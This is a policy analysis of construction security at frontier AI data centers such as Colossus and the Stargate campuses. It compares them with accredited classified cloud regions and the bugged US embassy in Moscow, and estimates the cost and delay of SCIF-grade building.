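Shackelford, also in the Abilene area, was the second site to start. Vantage Data Centers is the developer instead of Crusoe, while Oracle again owns the chips and OpenAI is the user. Construction began in September 2025, according to Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble*. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* listed the site as under construction with no computing power online. It projected 1,400 megawatts at a cost of $53 billion, considerably more than Abilene.

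The contractor Walbridge broke ground in 2026 on a $16 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan. Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, reported that about 700 union tradespeople would work there under a project labor agreement. Such an agreement sets pay and working conditions before hiring starts and often has contractors hire through the unions. It might give the owner a more stable and better-documented crew, but it does not substitute for background checks.

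OpenAI and Oracle are therefore relying on at least three builders in three places. If they wanted the same construction security at every site, they would have to write the requirements into each contract. They may have done this, but neither appears to have published a common standard.

### Public evidence on construction security

xAI, OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe have said a good deal about speed, chips and power at these sites. They do not appear to have published how they vetted construction workers, who could enter which areas, or which suppliers they refused to use. There is also no known public report of a break-in, a hidden device or a government security inspection during construction at Colossus or the Stargate campuses.

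The companies' silence doesn't prove that they took no precautions, because even a well-protected site would have good reason to keep its security plan from attackers. The lack of reported breaches is also weak evidence that any precautions worked.

The companies were in some ways more open than a SCIF project could be. Supermicro sponsored a filmed tour inside Colossus, and Kennedy published the video on X and YouTube, so xAI evidently did not treat the appearance of its data hall as a secret. On September 23, 2025, an Oracle executive showed journalists around the Abilene project, when at least seven of its eight buildings were still unfinished. Neither visit shows that access was loosely controlled, because companies can escort visitors with cameras and keep them away from sensitive areas.

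Epoch's sources for Abilene include an air permit application for the first two buildings, which contains blueprints. A state filing also describes four data halls and an office and gives an expected completion date. A SCIF project could not have put its plans in a public file. The blueprints in the air permit application may show little more than the outline of the buildings and the equipment outside, but at least some of the drawings were not controlled as the second part of the test requires.

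xAI's attitude to requirements might also be relevant. The company writes that it "questioned everything" and "removed whatever was unnecessary" to finish Colossus on time. SpaceX describes a similar routine called "The Algorithm", which begins by making requirements "less dumb" and then deletes unneeded parts and processes. A security inspection that holds up the wallboard for two days would be an obvious candidate for deletion. This is only a guess about how xAI applied the principle, and there are reasons to think better of the newer sites. SpaceX also runs Starshield, a secure satellite network for US government and national security customers, so the company that now owns Colossus has experience with sensitive work. It did not own xAI when the factory conversion took place.

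SpaceX also describes its approach to construction as "vertically integrated", meaning that it does more of the work itself. This could help security because fewer outside firms would have drawings and badges. It could also remove a check, because the people responsible for the schedule would be supervising their own work.

Outsiders have examined Colossus closely, but mainly for pollution. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes fights over permits for the dozens of temporary gas turbines that power the site's expansion. An air-quality regulator has some of an Accrediting Official's power, because it can refuse a permit and delay a project, but it has no reason to check who installed the door alarms.

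Some federal security rules apply to ordinary data centers. WilmerHale lists reviews of foreign investment and of property near military sites, a Justice Department program that limits foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls on advanced chips. None of these rules requires an official to approve the construction plan or inspect the walls before the site opens.

Silence about accreditation is more informative than silence about guards or vetting, because a company can announce that the government has accredited its building without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Cloud companies make such announcements to win customers, and the owners of Colossus and Abilene would have good commercial reasons to do the same. Probably neither site has passed a comparable inspection, although no public information settles the question.

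### Classified regions at Amazon and Microsoft

Cloud companies group their data centers into "regions", each serving one part of a country or one type of customer. According to MeriTalk, Amazon Web Services (AWS) has run a region for the US government's Top Secret data since 2014 and later added a second. In October 2025, AWS opened its second region for data classified as Secret (AWS, 2025). Microsoft has three regions for Secret data and at least two for Top Secret.

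Two directives are relevant to these sites: ICD 503 governs the approval of computer systems that handle intelligence, and ICD 705 governs the rooms. A cloud company could have approved systems in unapproved rooms, or the reverse, so approval of one is little evidence that the other is approved.

When Microsoft opened its Top Secret cloud, it announced that the government had authorized the systems under ICD 503 and that the facilities were "accredited to meet the ICD 705 standards". It makes a similar statement about its Secret regions, where it says cleared US citizens run the service. These are the clearest public examples of a private company getting data centers approved under the building rules for classified facilities.

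AWS is less specific. It describes the data centers in its newest Secret region as "designed, built, accredited, and operated" to meet Intelligence Community Directives, but does not name ICD 705. For its Top Secret cloud, AWS names ICD 503 and describes complete physical and network isolation, with support from cleared US citizens. It says in a blog post that it designed and built the region to meet government requirements. AWS does not mention separate accreditation for the Top Secret buildings in these statements, but they almost certainly have it, since agencies have kept top-secret data there for more than a decade.

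Neither AWS nor Microsoft appears to publish the floor area or power of its classified sites. AWS says that its regions have several "Availability Zones", each made up of one or more separate data centers, so a region spans several data centers rather than a single secure room. Microsoft opened its Top Secret cloud with more than 60 services, but that doesn't show how many buildings it uses. One building at Abilene has about 103 megawatts of computing equipment, and there is no public evidence that anyone has accredited a data center of that size.

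The construction times are not public either, but in December 2020 Microsoft wrote that it had recently finished building its Top Secret regions and was working with the government on accreditation. It announced general availability about eight months later, in August 2021. xAI took roughly half that time to convert the Memphis factory and get 100,000 chips running.

The eight months covered more than building inspections. Microsoft also needed approval for its computer systems, and it may have spent part of the period preparing services for customers. If the inspections ran alongside that work, they may have added little or no delay. But the eight months don't include any time that security rules added during design and construction.

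Microsoft had a strong reason to accept the wait. Top-secret approval was a key requirement of its work on JEDI, a $10 billion Defense Department cloud contract that the department later canceled. The contract's winner had to provide secret and top-secret capacity by a deadline, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft unwraps top secret cloud* (2021). Without accreditation, Microsoft could not have sold the service. The government could also act as sponsor because it wanted to use the buildings. An AI company building for its own models has neither a government sponsor nor a customer that requires accreditation.

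### The projects against the three-part test

In the table below, "yes" means that a company has publicly claimed to meet that part of the test or to hold an accreditation that depends on it. For example, Microsoft does not describe its Construction Security Plans, but an Accrediting Official would have reviewed the construction records before accrediting the facilities under ICD 705. These entries rest on the companies' own statements, though a false claim would be risky when the customer is the agency that approves the building.

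The sites rated "not known" differ widely. AWS's Top Secret buildings are probably accredited, while Colossus and Abilene probably are not. The companies behind the AI sites may have had strict rules for workers and deliveries, or hardly any. Abilene's blueprints are public, which counts against its control of drawings but is not enough to fail its whole construction process. No AI site gets a "no", because no public source rules out any of the three parts.

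| Project | Building specification | Controlled building process | Independent accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Colossus 2 | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Stargate Abilene | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Stargate Shackelford | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Stargate Michigan | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Microsoft Top Secret regions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
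| Microsoft Secret regions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AWS Secret-West | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AWS Top Secret regions | Yes | Not known | Not known |

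## The argument for government-grade construction security

The case for building AI data centers under government-style rules rests on four premises:

1. The most capable state agencies will target frontier AI data centers.
2. Access during construction gives them something that later security measures do not remove.
3. The owner cannot repair the weakness quickly once the building is finished.
4. The need for a secure site may become urgent faster than anyone can build one.

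The argument depends on all four premises. If later measures could undo whatever a spy did during construction, the owner could rely on them instead of securing construction. If repairs were quick, or if the owner could count on years of warning, it could build at full speed now and pay for security once the threat was clearer.

### Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential case for urgency. According to Harris and Harris, he wrote an internal memo criticizing OpenAI's security, and the company later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that companies might develop superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every task, before the end of the decade. He expected alarming demonstrations or accidents before then to alert the national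 security agencies. He thought the government would then consider measures that had seemed outrageous, from locking down the AI labs to nationalizing their research.

If that happened, the government would have to start with whatever data centers companies had already built. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, spent a year studying what a national superintelligence project would need. For their April 2025 report, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators, AI researchers, and executives at companies that design and build data centers.

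In November 2024, Harris and Harris visited a working AI data center with a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. The group asked questions a normal customer would not, such as who made the fire alarms and which company built the building. Harris and Harris concluded that a typical data center guards well against some threats and badly against others. For example, staff and visitors often have trouble photographing the data halls, but would find it easy to do something else, which Harris and Harris redacted.

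They trace this unevenness to how companies set their requirements. Builders and operators usually follow their contracts with the data center's users, and the industry has no common framework, so each site's protection depends on how much risk the companies involved will tolerate. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the think tank American Security Project, adds that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers.

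Harris and Harris mainly argue that security "can't be bolted on later". They want people with experience attacking such sites to advise on new data centers from the design stage, and they want a national project to build on undeveloped land far from cities.

The claim is hard to check. The authors removed long passages from the public version, did not identify the data center they visited, and quoted nearly all their sources anonymously. They had good reason to leave out details that would help an attacker, but readers cannot tell how many interviews support a given conclusion. Gladstone also has a commercial interest in the government taking AI security seriously. Perrigo asked OpenAI about security failures that a former employee had described to the authors, and the company replied that the claims "appear outdated" (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*).

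### Whether state agencies will target frontier data centers

Several prosecutions show foreign interest in American AI and technology companies. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In November 2026 prosecutors charged a Russian national over alleged surveillance of employees at Palantir, a technology and defense company. The FBI believes the Russian government recruited, directed and paid him (Durns, *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*, 2026).

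Similar concerns arose the same month after a report that a suspected Chinese operative had targeted Nvidia's chief executive. *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns against treating the Nvidia allegations as evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign.

These cases involved people and documents, not data centers. Gladstone AI told Perrigo that it had learned of one attack on an AI data center in which someone stole intellectual property, and of an attempted attack on another that could have shut it down for months. It named neither site. Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf are better evidence because they were public. The American Security Project notes that Iranian state media justified them as a way to investigate whether the sites supported US military and intelligence work.

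States also set up access long before they need it. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. CISA believed China wanted to be able to disrupt those services in a conflict over Taiwan. A state that patient might well consider planting something in a building that will not hold a valuable model for another two years. But China got into those systems through computer networks, which suggests it may not need physical access to the building.

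#### Easier ways to obtain a model

A state that wants a capable model has easier options than infiltrating a construction site, such as distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

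Anthropic had already disclosed in February that three of the companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as Just Security recounts. They did not need to go near a data center to do this. Spies can also hack a company's network or recruit its employees. For an AI company with a limited security budget, detecting fake accounts and vetting staff may prevent more theft today than shielding the walls of a data hall.

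This objection is weaker over the life of a building. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities but does not reveal its weights, and Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has argued that the copied abilities may not hold up as companies get better at detecting it. Durns argues that spies go after employees when they cannot easily reach the technology itself. If companies protect their accounts, networks and employees better, the building becomes a more attractive target by comparison, and by then its walls may be several years old.

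#### Stopping the machines

Distillation would not help a state shut down a data center. The American Security Project is mainly worried about "continuity of compute", meaning that AI systems keep running when government agencies and essential services depend on them. It ranks power disruptions, military or other physical strikes, and cyberattacks as the most acute threats. It recommends investing at least $500 billion more in AI computing by 2030 than is already projected, partly to provide spare capacity, but only $2 billion more in cyber and physical defenses.

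The rules for SCIFs would do little about any of the three. Protecting secrets can even conflict with keeping a service running. An AI company that runs the same model at four sites can keep operating if it loses one, but it has to guard four copies of the weights. Harris and Harris answer that the two goals are connected, because a company that lost its secure data center would have to move its work to a less secure one.

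Construction security is relevant to one kind of sabotage, in which someone hides the means of attack during construction and uses it later. In a paper on protecting AI infrastructure, ARI (2026) judges that a hidden compromise in a system that still seems to work is worse than an attack that takes it offline. There is good evidence that states are interested in AI companies and some evidence that they will attack data centers, but much less evidence that they would choose to attack through the builders.

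### What builders could leave behind

The US embassy in Moscow is the best-known test of whether later security measures can undo an attack during construction. In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange sites for new embassies. A 1972 agreement allowed Soviet workers to make concrete parts for the American building away from the site. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012), the State Department argued that Soviet labor would be cheaper. Construction started in 1979.

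American officials expected the Soviets to plant listening devices and relied on later controls to deal with them. "We had a strategy for finding it," the State Department's security chief, Robert Lamb, later told Congress, as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State*. US intelligence agencies believed at the time that they could neutralize any bugs they found.

The Soviets were much more careful when building their own embassy in Washington during the same period. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compares the two projects.

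| Practice | Soviet embassy in Washington | US embassy in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Poured on site only | Precast parts made elsewhere by the Soviets, with no US supervision |
| Drawings | Rooms labeled only as office areas | Almost every office labeled by name |
| Materials | Full inspection before use, with work stopped if in doubt | Less exacting inspection, with priority for the schedule |
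| Supervision | About 30 people for 100 workers | 20 to 30 people for 600 to 800 workers |
| Worker identification | Strict badge system | No effective system |

US officials had warnings about the embassy building as early as 1979, but let work continue until August 1985. The committee blamed this partly on the desire to finish the project. Inspectors eventually found listening devices in the concrete and at joints between steel beams. Some reinforcing bars were themselves transmitters. Soviet workers had also thrown loose electronic parts, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse anyone scanning it. In 1987, *Soviets' elaborate bug network makes embassy 'listening device'* reported officials as saying that removing some of the devices would permanently damage the building's support structure.

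The Moscow case strongly supports the second premise. The Americans knew what to expect, sent specialists to look for it, and still ended up with a building they could not trust. The committee judged that countering the system fully would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

#### How far an embassy resembles a data center

The Soviet government controlled the workers who built the US embassy in Moscow, the factory that made its concrete parts, and the neighborhood around it. A foreign agency would have none of these advantages in Texas. It might get a few people onto a crew of several thousand, but it could not redesign the structure or run the concrete plant. US rules for SCIFs reflect this difference by reserving their toughest construction measures for projects abroad.

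The devices in Moscow were also there to capture conversations, which contain far less data than model weights. A hidden transmitter with the capacity of a standard digital phone line, 64 kilobits per second, would need about four years to send a one-terabyte model. It could send a decryption key in a fraction of a second, but the key would be useful only to someone who also had the encrypted weights. Harris and Harris think that some states may be able to extract weights directly from a computer's stray signals under certain conditions, but they blacked out their evidence.

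Imported equipment is the closest parallel to the precast concrete in Moscow. Oligarch Watch's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* cites customs records for at least eight shipments of Chinese-made transformers, weighing 2,218 metric tons in total, to the xAI affiliate that manages Colossus. As in Moscow, companies in a rival country made essential parts of the site out of the owner's sight. The records do not show that anyone tampered with the transformers. Removing a transformer, unlike removing a concrete wall, does not require demolition, but a replacement may take years to arrive.

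Oligarch Watch also describes a lawsuit in which xAI accused a subcontractor's former technician of photographing the inside of Colossus without permission and posting the pictures online. xAI's lawyers suspected a "larger nefarious plan", but the quoted parts of their filing offer little evidence of one beyond the number of photographs and his alleged foreign ties. Whatever his motive, a subcontractor's employee apparently had enough access to record the layout in his first month.

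Chinese firms built the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, and in January 2017 the organization's technicians noticed that its servers were unusually busy between midnight and 2 a.m. Investigators found that the servers were sending out large amounts of data every night, according to a Le Monde report cited by the Baker Institute (2025). China has denied spying on the African Union. If the report is right, the company or country that supplies a building can exploit that position for years. But the technicians caught the leak by watching network traffic, and the second premise is that later controls like this one will fail.

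#### The lack of a confirmed case

No one has publicly confirmed an implant in the structure of an AI data center. This is the most serious gap in the argument, because its premise then depends on cases from other kinds of buildings, in countries where the suspected spies had much more control.

The lack of reported cases is less reassuring because no AI company is known to have searched a data center's structure the way US inspectors searched the new embassy building in Moscow. The NSA sent a specialist team there in 1982, and inspectors later worked around the clock in the unheated building. American Security Project says operators have no general duty to report physical intrusions, so an owner that found one could keep it secret.

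The evidence therefore supports a narrower premise, that a determined state with extensive control over builders or suppliers can hide something that later searches will not reliably find. It is unknown whether a few agents on an American site could do the same, and they might gain more from studying the layout or altering equipment than from putting anything in the walls.

### Whether the owner could repair it later

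When work stopped in Moscow on August 17, 1985, the office building was 65 percent complete. In 1987, the Senate committee recommended demolishing it because its members thought nobody could be sure of finding every device. The government had already spent $23 million of the building's $65 million budget. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who studied the problem for five months, proposed replacing only the top three of its eight floors.

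In 1988, President Reagan chose to demolish the bugged U.S. chancery in Moscow completely, but the building survived. His administration had rejected partial demolition and soundproof "safe rooms" as less secure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Raze Bugged Moscow Offices*. The CIA had apparently supported demolition in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Urges Demolition of U.S. Chancery*. By 1991, the CIA and the State Department both wanted to keep most of the structure and add secure floors, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *When the Walls Have Ears*, which argued that this would be far cheaper.

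In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the US ambassador the plans for the bugging system and some of its devices, hoping the Americans could then finish the embassy building. The ambassador, Robert Strauss, replied that people would assume the KGB had handed over three-quarters of the bugs and kept the rest, so the disclosure did not make the building trustworthy.

Russia agreed in 1992 to let the United States finish the embassy building with largely American workers and materials. Congress approved $240 million for the project two years later. Contractors demolished the building down to its sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse. They needed Top Secret clearances, and armed American guards escorted their materials into Russia from Finland. The embassy put sensitive work on the new floors and used the old ones for public functions. The building opened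 in May 2000, almost 15 years after work had stopped, at a total cost of more than $370 million.

The cost supports the third premise. Before adjusting for inflation, the rebuilding budget alone was nearly four times the office building's original budget. The delay is weaker evidence. Reconstruction began in September 1997 and took about two years and eight months, but the previous 12 years were taken up mostly by arguments in Washington and negotiations with Moscow, and a company could decide much faster. It would also have a stronger reason to persuade itself that nothing was wrong, because idle chips are so expensive.

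The Americans also never fully repaired the old building. They used it for less sensitive work and built a secure space on top. An AI company could do something similar by moving its most valuable models to a new hall on the same campus and leaving ordinary computing in the suspect one. This would work only if the campus had enough spare power and the company could build the new hall securely.

#### Gladstone's claim that retrofits will fail

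A finished data center may lack a protection, such as shielding, or someone may have tampered with it. Engineers can often add missing protection, at a price. Suspected tampering is harder to deal with because the owner has to establish that nothing is there. Moscow is an example of tampering, but Harris and Harris's argument against retrofits is mostly about missing protection.

Their best example is TEMPEST, which involves containing stray signals. They argue that a data center designed for this needs its servers set apart from the inner and outer walls, which changes the footprint of the whole campus. An owner could create some space by removing racks but would lose computing capacity. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that companies could end up with dozens of sites that are "essentially stranded assets".

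Harris and Harris offer less support for this claim than their wording suggests. They write that "several teams" were studying whether an existing data center could reach the necessary level and had preliminarily concluded that it could not, but they do not identify the teams or describe their methods. Elsewhere they write only that retrofits "probably" won't work, recommend government funding for trial retrofits, and describe one serious weakness as fairly cheap to fix. They also accept that if the government recognizes the danger late, it will have "no choice" but to retrofit important sites urgently.

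*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, makes the more cautious claim that including security features from the start is simpler, more cost-effective and "sometimes necessary". This fits the evidence better. Owners can add locks, cameras and alarms to almost any building, but the distance between the servers and the outer wall is much harder to change, and nobody can create reliable records afterwards of who worked behind the wallboard.

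### Whether there would be enough warning

Harris and Harris doubt that it will be easy to start a secure data center once the need becomes clear, even though companies already build very large data centers in under two years. A security expert who works with the leading labs told them that measures for SL4, the level meant to stop most state operations, would take at least 18 months to two years under the conditions of early 2025. The expert also thought SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. The draft SL5 standard also warns of long lead times.

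The need for government-grade security could arise suddenly, because a model that becomes much more valuable between one training run and the next could make an ordinary data center a top intelligence target while builders are still on site. Researchers at AI labs told Harris and Harris in early 2025 that AI agents able to automate most software engineering were less than a year away. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so the researchers were at least right to expect rapid change.

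An owner who plans to wait for a clear warning is relying on someone else to give it, and might not hear about the change in time. Harris and Harris found that the labs did not receive regular threat intelligence from the government. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives complain that the help is often one-sided.

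But the same uncertainty about timing weakens the case for starting a special secure site now. If the need becomes urgent within a year, a site started today will open too late, and the company will have to improve the buildings it has. If the need is 10 or 15 years away, the company may have replaced the chips several times and rebuilt much of the power and cooling equipment before then. The case is strongest if the need arises in between, after a new site could open but before the company would want to rebuild it anyway. Nobody can say with much confidence that it will.

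An owner can take some cheap precautions before deciding whether government-grade security is justified. It can limit who receives the drawings, record which workers and materials went into each part of the building, and have someone independent photograph the walls before crews close them. These steps would give a later inspector records to check, though they would not make the building a SCIF or stop a top-priority state operation. The owner can take them only during construction.

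## What classified-grade construction would cost in money and time

Keeping records and photographing walls would add little to the cost of a data center. Shielded halls, restricted crews and an outside official with the power to delay opening would add far more. Nobody appears to have published a price for an AI data center built that way, and most of the available figures are for offices.

### The price of a SCIF

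In early 2025, Area Development put the cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives about $500 for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complicated ones. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that construction often costs more than $500. Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a company in the SCIF business, explains that small SCIFs cost more per square foot because they need the same rated door, alarm system and project management as large ones.

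These are total prices, so they don't show how much more a SCIF costs than ordinary space. They also may not all cover the same work. The Department of Defense's *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) uses $503 per square foot as its example price for an ordinary office building. A complete SCIF building is unlikely to cost less than that, so the lower market prices probably cover only fitting out a room in an existing building.

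The most detailed public source on the extra cost is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), which expired in 2014. Military planners used it to budget for SCIFs. They started with the price of an ordinary office building and added two multiples of that price, one for construction and one for "security administration", mainly the labor of planning security and watching the builders.

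For a SCIF of more than 50,000 square feet in the United States, the construction multiple is 0.7 without TEMPEST shielding and 1.4 with it. Security administration adds another 0.8 to 1.3, depending on the threat and the shielding. The table applies these multiples to the $503 office building and rounds to the nearest $50.

| Type of space | Extra construction, per sq ft | Security administration, per sq ft | Total extra, per sq ft |
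|---|---|---|---|
| No shielding, lowest threat | $350 | $400 | $750 |
| No shielding, highest threat | $350 | $600 | $950 |
| Shielding, lowest threat | $700 | $450 | $1,150 |
| Shielding, highest threat | $700 | $650 | $1,350 |

Security administration can cost more than the extra construction a SCIF requires. In the Corps' example, a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside a brigade headquarters, the extra construction costs $1.5 million and security administration costs $1.7 million. Much of the $1.7 million pays for on-site observers who watch the builders, which the rules for domestic SCIFs don't generally require. Without the observers, the extra cost in the table would fall to about $500 per square foot unshielded and $900 shielded.

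A contractor quoted in an older Construction Equipment Guide article said that even the most basic SCIF cost twice as much as ordinary office space. The Corps' construction multiple for a small, unshielded SCIF is also two. Both sources leave out some costs. The Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) excludes alarm installation, cybersecurity, supervision and some design costs from its baseline building prices, so a planner has to add those separately.

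Office prices could be too high or too low for a data hall. A square hall of 100,000 square feet has 100 times the floor area of a square 1,000-square-foot room but only 10 times the wall length, so reinforced walls should cost much less per square foot of floor. Shielding for the floor and ceiling doesn't get cheaper in this way, because the area to be shielded grows with the floor area. The hall also needs far more protected openings for power and cooling than an office, and there doesn't seem to be a published price for filtering a gigawatt of electricity. An extra $1,000 per square foot is a reasonable starting estimate, but the true cost could be half or double that.

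### Approval times and cleared workers

Area Development reports that a SCIF typically takes 12 to 18 months to accredit, but it doesn't say when that period begins, so the figure may include some construction time. It also warned that accreditation could take 24 to 36 months, assuming new SCIF rules arrived in 2025. The old specifications apparently remain in force, so the longer waits may never have happened.

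Much of the time may be spent waiting for officials. Adamo Security calls coordination with the Accrediting Official and other government representatives the biggest hurdle in accreditation, because these officials have large caseloads and usually want to visit the site. Re-accrediting a SCIF that recently lost its accreditation takes two months on average, and sometimes only days, according to Adamo Security's *The ICD 705 de-accreditation process and how the facility can be re-accredited*. Re-accreditation is easier because an official has already approved the room.

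Sources disagree about who may build a SCIF. Plante Moran tells contractors that they need cleared labor throughout construction and that everyone on the build must be a US citizen. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), which is more authoritative, confirms that uncleared US persons can do general construction on domestic projects. An AI company that relied on Plante Moran's description would overestimate the cost of following the domestic rules.

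A company that wanted cleared workers would have trouble predicting how long their clearances would take. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found significant reliability problems in clearance data. *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program* (Collins, 2026) reported that auditors had also found deficiencies in the development of the government's new vetting system.

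#### What happened with embassies

US embassies provide the best public record of how security requirements affect a large construction program. After the 1998 bombings in Kenya and Tanzania, the State Department set out to replace more than 180 overseas buildings. GAO's *Embassy Construction* (2003) attributed project delays to changes in security requirements, contractors' difficulty hiring people with the right clearances and skills, unexpected site conditions, and civil unrest.

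GAO's *Embassy Construction* (2009) draws on interviews with 17 contractors that had won embassy projects. Fifteen said that finding qualified workers with clearances was a major or moderate challenge. Several complained that cleared workers would leave an unfinished project for better pay or a more appealing location, so contractors had to match rival offers to keep them. The contractors had lost money on 22 of their 53 completed projects.

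Design approval caused delays too. The State Department had to certify to Congress that each embassy would be secure, and several contractors said getting the design approved used up much of the time allowed for construction. Four complained that reviewers sent 500 to 1,000 comments per project, each of which needed an answer. Six felt unable to start building until they had a fully approved design.

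According to GAO's *Embassy Construction* (2018), the State Department had completed 77 secure embassies by September 2017, far short of its goal of 180 by 2018. The office that reviewed designs said it was understaffed, and three of the five contractors GAO spoke to were unlikely to bid again.

Security was only one cause of these problems. Embassy contractors also had to get materials through foreign customs, cope with exchange rates and work in remote places. The State Department set very short schedules, which one contractor called "absolutely insane", though after its reforms it still delivered more buildings in less time than under earlier programs. A data center in Texas would avoid most of the problems of building abroad, but the shortage of cleared workers and the slow design reviews could happen anywhere if the government imposed the same requirements on many projects at once.

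### A one-gigawatt campus

Consider a campus with one gigawatt of power for computing equipment, slightly more than Abilene has. Two sums give a rough cost for building it like a SCIF:

- Direct premium = hardened area × extra cost per square foot
- Delay cost = (value of computing equipment ÷ useful life) × length of delay

If the owner hardens one million square feet at an extra $1,000 each, the direct premium is $1 billion.

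Estimates of the equipment's value vary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a typical campus at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks would cost $9.1 million and draw 220 kilowatts, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. At that rate, a gigawatt would power about 4,545 racks, which would cost $41 billion. By October Bernstein had cut its estimate to $7.52 million a rack, or $34 billion for the same number of racks, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026).

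Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* that Foxconn's chairman has also used the $9.1 million figure. The chairman's other numbers match Bernstein's so closely that he was probably repeating its estimate, so they don't count as independent support.

If the equipment costs $40 billion and lasts five years, the middle of the reported four-to-six-year range, it loses about $667 million of its value each month, or $22 million a day. The $1 billion premium equals the value lost in about six weeks of delay. With Epoch's figure of $30 billion for hardware, the monthly loss is $500 million and the premium equals two months of delay. In both cases the premium is roughly 2 percent of the cost of the campus.

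Depreciation is a reasonable basis for this calculation because chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. Newer chips will make them uncompetitive at about the same date even if the data center opens late. Bernstein also found that depreciation costs a data center owner several times as much as electricity.

#### Lost revenue

The loss is larger if the campus would have made a profit. Suppose its revenue would be $15 billion a year, a round number chosen only for illustration. At Bernstein's relatively high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the whole site would cost about $1.7 billion a year. The owner doesn't pay for that electricity while the machines are off, so the delay costs about $1.1 billion a month. At that rate, the security premium equals the cost of only about four weeks of delay.

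This figure replaces the $667 million and should not be added to it, because the revenue would have paid for the chips. An owner expecting less revenue would lose less.

The calculation can also overstate the loss, because an owner who sees a delay coming may be able to postpone chip deliveries or send the racks to another site. Bernstein's estimate of the cost of a rack fell by 17 percent in four months, so a buyer who waited might have paid less. The owner bears the full cost of delay when it has already paid for chips that it cannot use elsewhere.

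#### Varying the area and the delay

One million square feet allows 220 square feet for each rack, far more than a rack and its share of the aisles would need, and would include rooms for electrical, cooling and network equipment. The Department of Defense advises designers to keep utilities and building support spaces outside the secure area, which suggests that the owner could harden much less. Hardening 250,000 square feet would still allow 55 square feet for each rack. If the owner hardened whole buildings, the area might be several times larger.

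The table below combines the direct premium, at $1,000 per square foot, with a delay cost of $667 million a month.

| Hardened area | No delay | One month | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 sq ft | $0.25 billion | $0.92 billion | $2.25 billion | $4.25 billion |
| 1 million sq ft | $1 billion | $1.67 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| 3 million sq ft | $3 billion | $3.67 billion | $5 billion | $7 billion |

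For the smaller areas, the length of the delay soon matters more than the price of the walls. If the finished campus sat idle for the 12 to 18 months that Area Development gives for accreditation, the owner would lose $8 billion to $12 billion. An eight-month wait, like the one between Microsoft finishing its Top Secret regions and opening them, would cost the owner $5.3 billion. These are worst cases, because officials can do much of their work before a building is complete.

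### When security work delays the opening

Security work delays a data center's opening only if it is on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must be done one after another before the site can open. Other tasks can run somewhat late without delaying the opening.

Suppose a building will be ready in month 17 but will not have power until month 20. Two months of extra security work would fit within the three-month wait for power, so no computing time would be lost. Five months of work would delay the opening by two months, at a cost of $1.3 billion for the example campus. If the owner brought in temporary turbines and had power by month 16, even the two-month job would delay the opening.

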